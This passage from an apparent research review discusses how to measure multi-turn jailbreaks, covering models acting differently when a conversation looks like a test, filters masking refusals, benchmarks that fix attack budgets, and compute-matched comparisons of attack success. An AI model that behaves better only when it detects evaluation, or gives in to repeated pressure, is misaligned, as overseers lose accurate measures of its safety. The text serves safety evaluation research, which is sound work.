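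Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, and some groups will look more artificial than others. For example, real users don't receive fifty replies of "Acknowledged". *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives models the same request with and without a statement that it belongs to a safety evaluation, and removes that statement before the judge sees the exchange. Adding this comparison to each group would show whether looking like a test affects the result. In Jordan's main experiment, none of the 5,400 replies that followed the larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can detect a tactic without mentioning it.

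The last problem is that a developer's external filter can block a reply, so the user sees a refusal that the model never made. A filter that reads the whole conversation may also block more often when the history contains harmful concessions, which would hide the effect that the first test looks for. Jordan logged these blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Researchers can run open-weight models without these filters.

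### Holding the pressure constant

A fair comparison between a long conversation and a series of fresh requests requires equal pressure, which can be defined in more than one way. *MT-JailBench* divides a multi-turn test into five parts that researchers can swap one at a time: the overall strategy, the method of writing messages, the method of revising failed ones, the rule for when to continue or start again, and the judge. It also fixes the number of turns, retries and restarts.

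These choices greatly affect the results. In the benchmark, reducing the allowance from as many as 50 interactions to ten, with no restarts, lowered one method's success against GPT-5 from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another's stayed at about 24%. Requiring three judges to agree lowered one method's success against GPT-4o from 86.8% to 17.6%. For the tests proposed here, a researcher would fix all five parts and vary only the history, the reminder or the repair.

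Ehghaghi and colleagues measure pressure by the computation an attack uses. A model with *N* parameters that processes *L* tokens performs roughly

2 × N × L

arithmetic operations. They add up this cost for the model under test, any model that writes the attacks and the judge, then plot the share of successful attacks against the total. The computation needed to reach 50% summarises the curve. For one kind of attack on Tulu 3, a model with a public training recipe, the figure was 9.2 trillion operations for the base model and 52.4 trillion after supervised fine-tuning. It then fell to 40.9 trillion after preference training and 25.7 trillion after reinforcement learning. A success rate for a fixed number of tries would not have shown how much cheaper the attack had become.

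Their attacks all refine a single prompt, and computation is harder to compare when the attack is a conversation. Suppose each exchange adds 500 tokens and the model processes the whole history again at every turn. Ten turns then involve 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500 tokens, while ten fresh requests involve 5,000. An attacker who sends fresh requests therefore gets ten tries if the study matches the number of messages, but 55 if it matches computation. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the attacker succeeds at least once 40% of the time with ten tries and 94% with 55. The same conversation could therefore look more dangerous than repeated fresh requests when messages are matched and less dangerous when computation is matched, so studies should report both comparisons.

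Computation is also a poor measure of how persuasive a message is. The pupil's complaint about slow service takes almost no computation to process, and it worked. Replaying identical user messages in every group is simpler for the first four tests. A second set of conversations, with a live user and a fixed budget, would then test whether the findings hold when the user adapts.

### Combinations still missing

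Researchers have run parts of all six tests, but mostly on different models and with different kinds of pressure. No published study appears to follow the same conversations from the first refusal until the model gives in, while also recording how the model judges its own reply, how honest it is on unrelated tasks and how it responds to a reminder. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether the conversations in which the model gets worse at recognizing a bad reply are also the ones in which a reminder doesn't work.

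One experiment could cover the first four tests. The 2,080 conversations from the sample-size calculation would provide the four histories. Researchers would then make four copies of each conversation after the final reply: two to get the two verdicts, one to test honesty, and one to give a reminder followed by more pressure. That adds 8,320 short continuations for each model, which is not many for this field. Salmani and Lewis generated 15,000 conversations of over a hundred messages each. With an open-weight model, researchers could also measure internal activity in the same conversations to check the position on the Assistant Axis and the harm signal.

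The user should also state the request plainly and then just repeat it, as the pupil did, because the studies of internal activity, including the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues, left that case out.

The gap is larger for repairs. *HARC* and similar methods need to be tested against pressure that builds over many turns, with other values measured before and after, and ideally on models from several pretraining runs. Outside researchers can't run this test on the strongest commercial models because it requires access to the weights. Developers could, and an institute such as AISI could at least run the first four tests with the filters off, as it did for some of them when it studied GPT-6 Astra.
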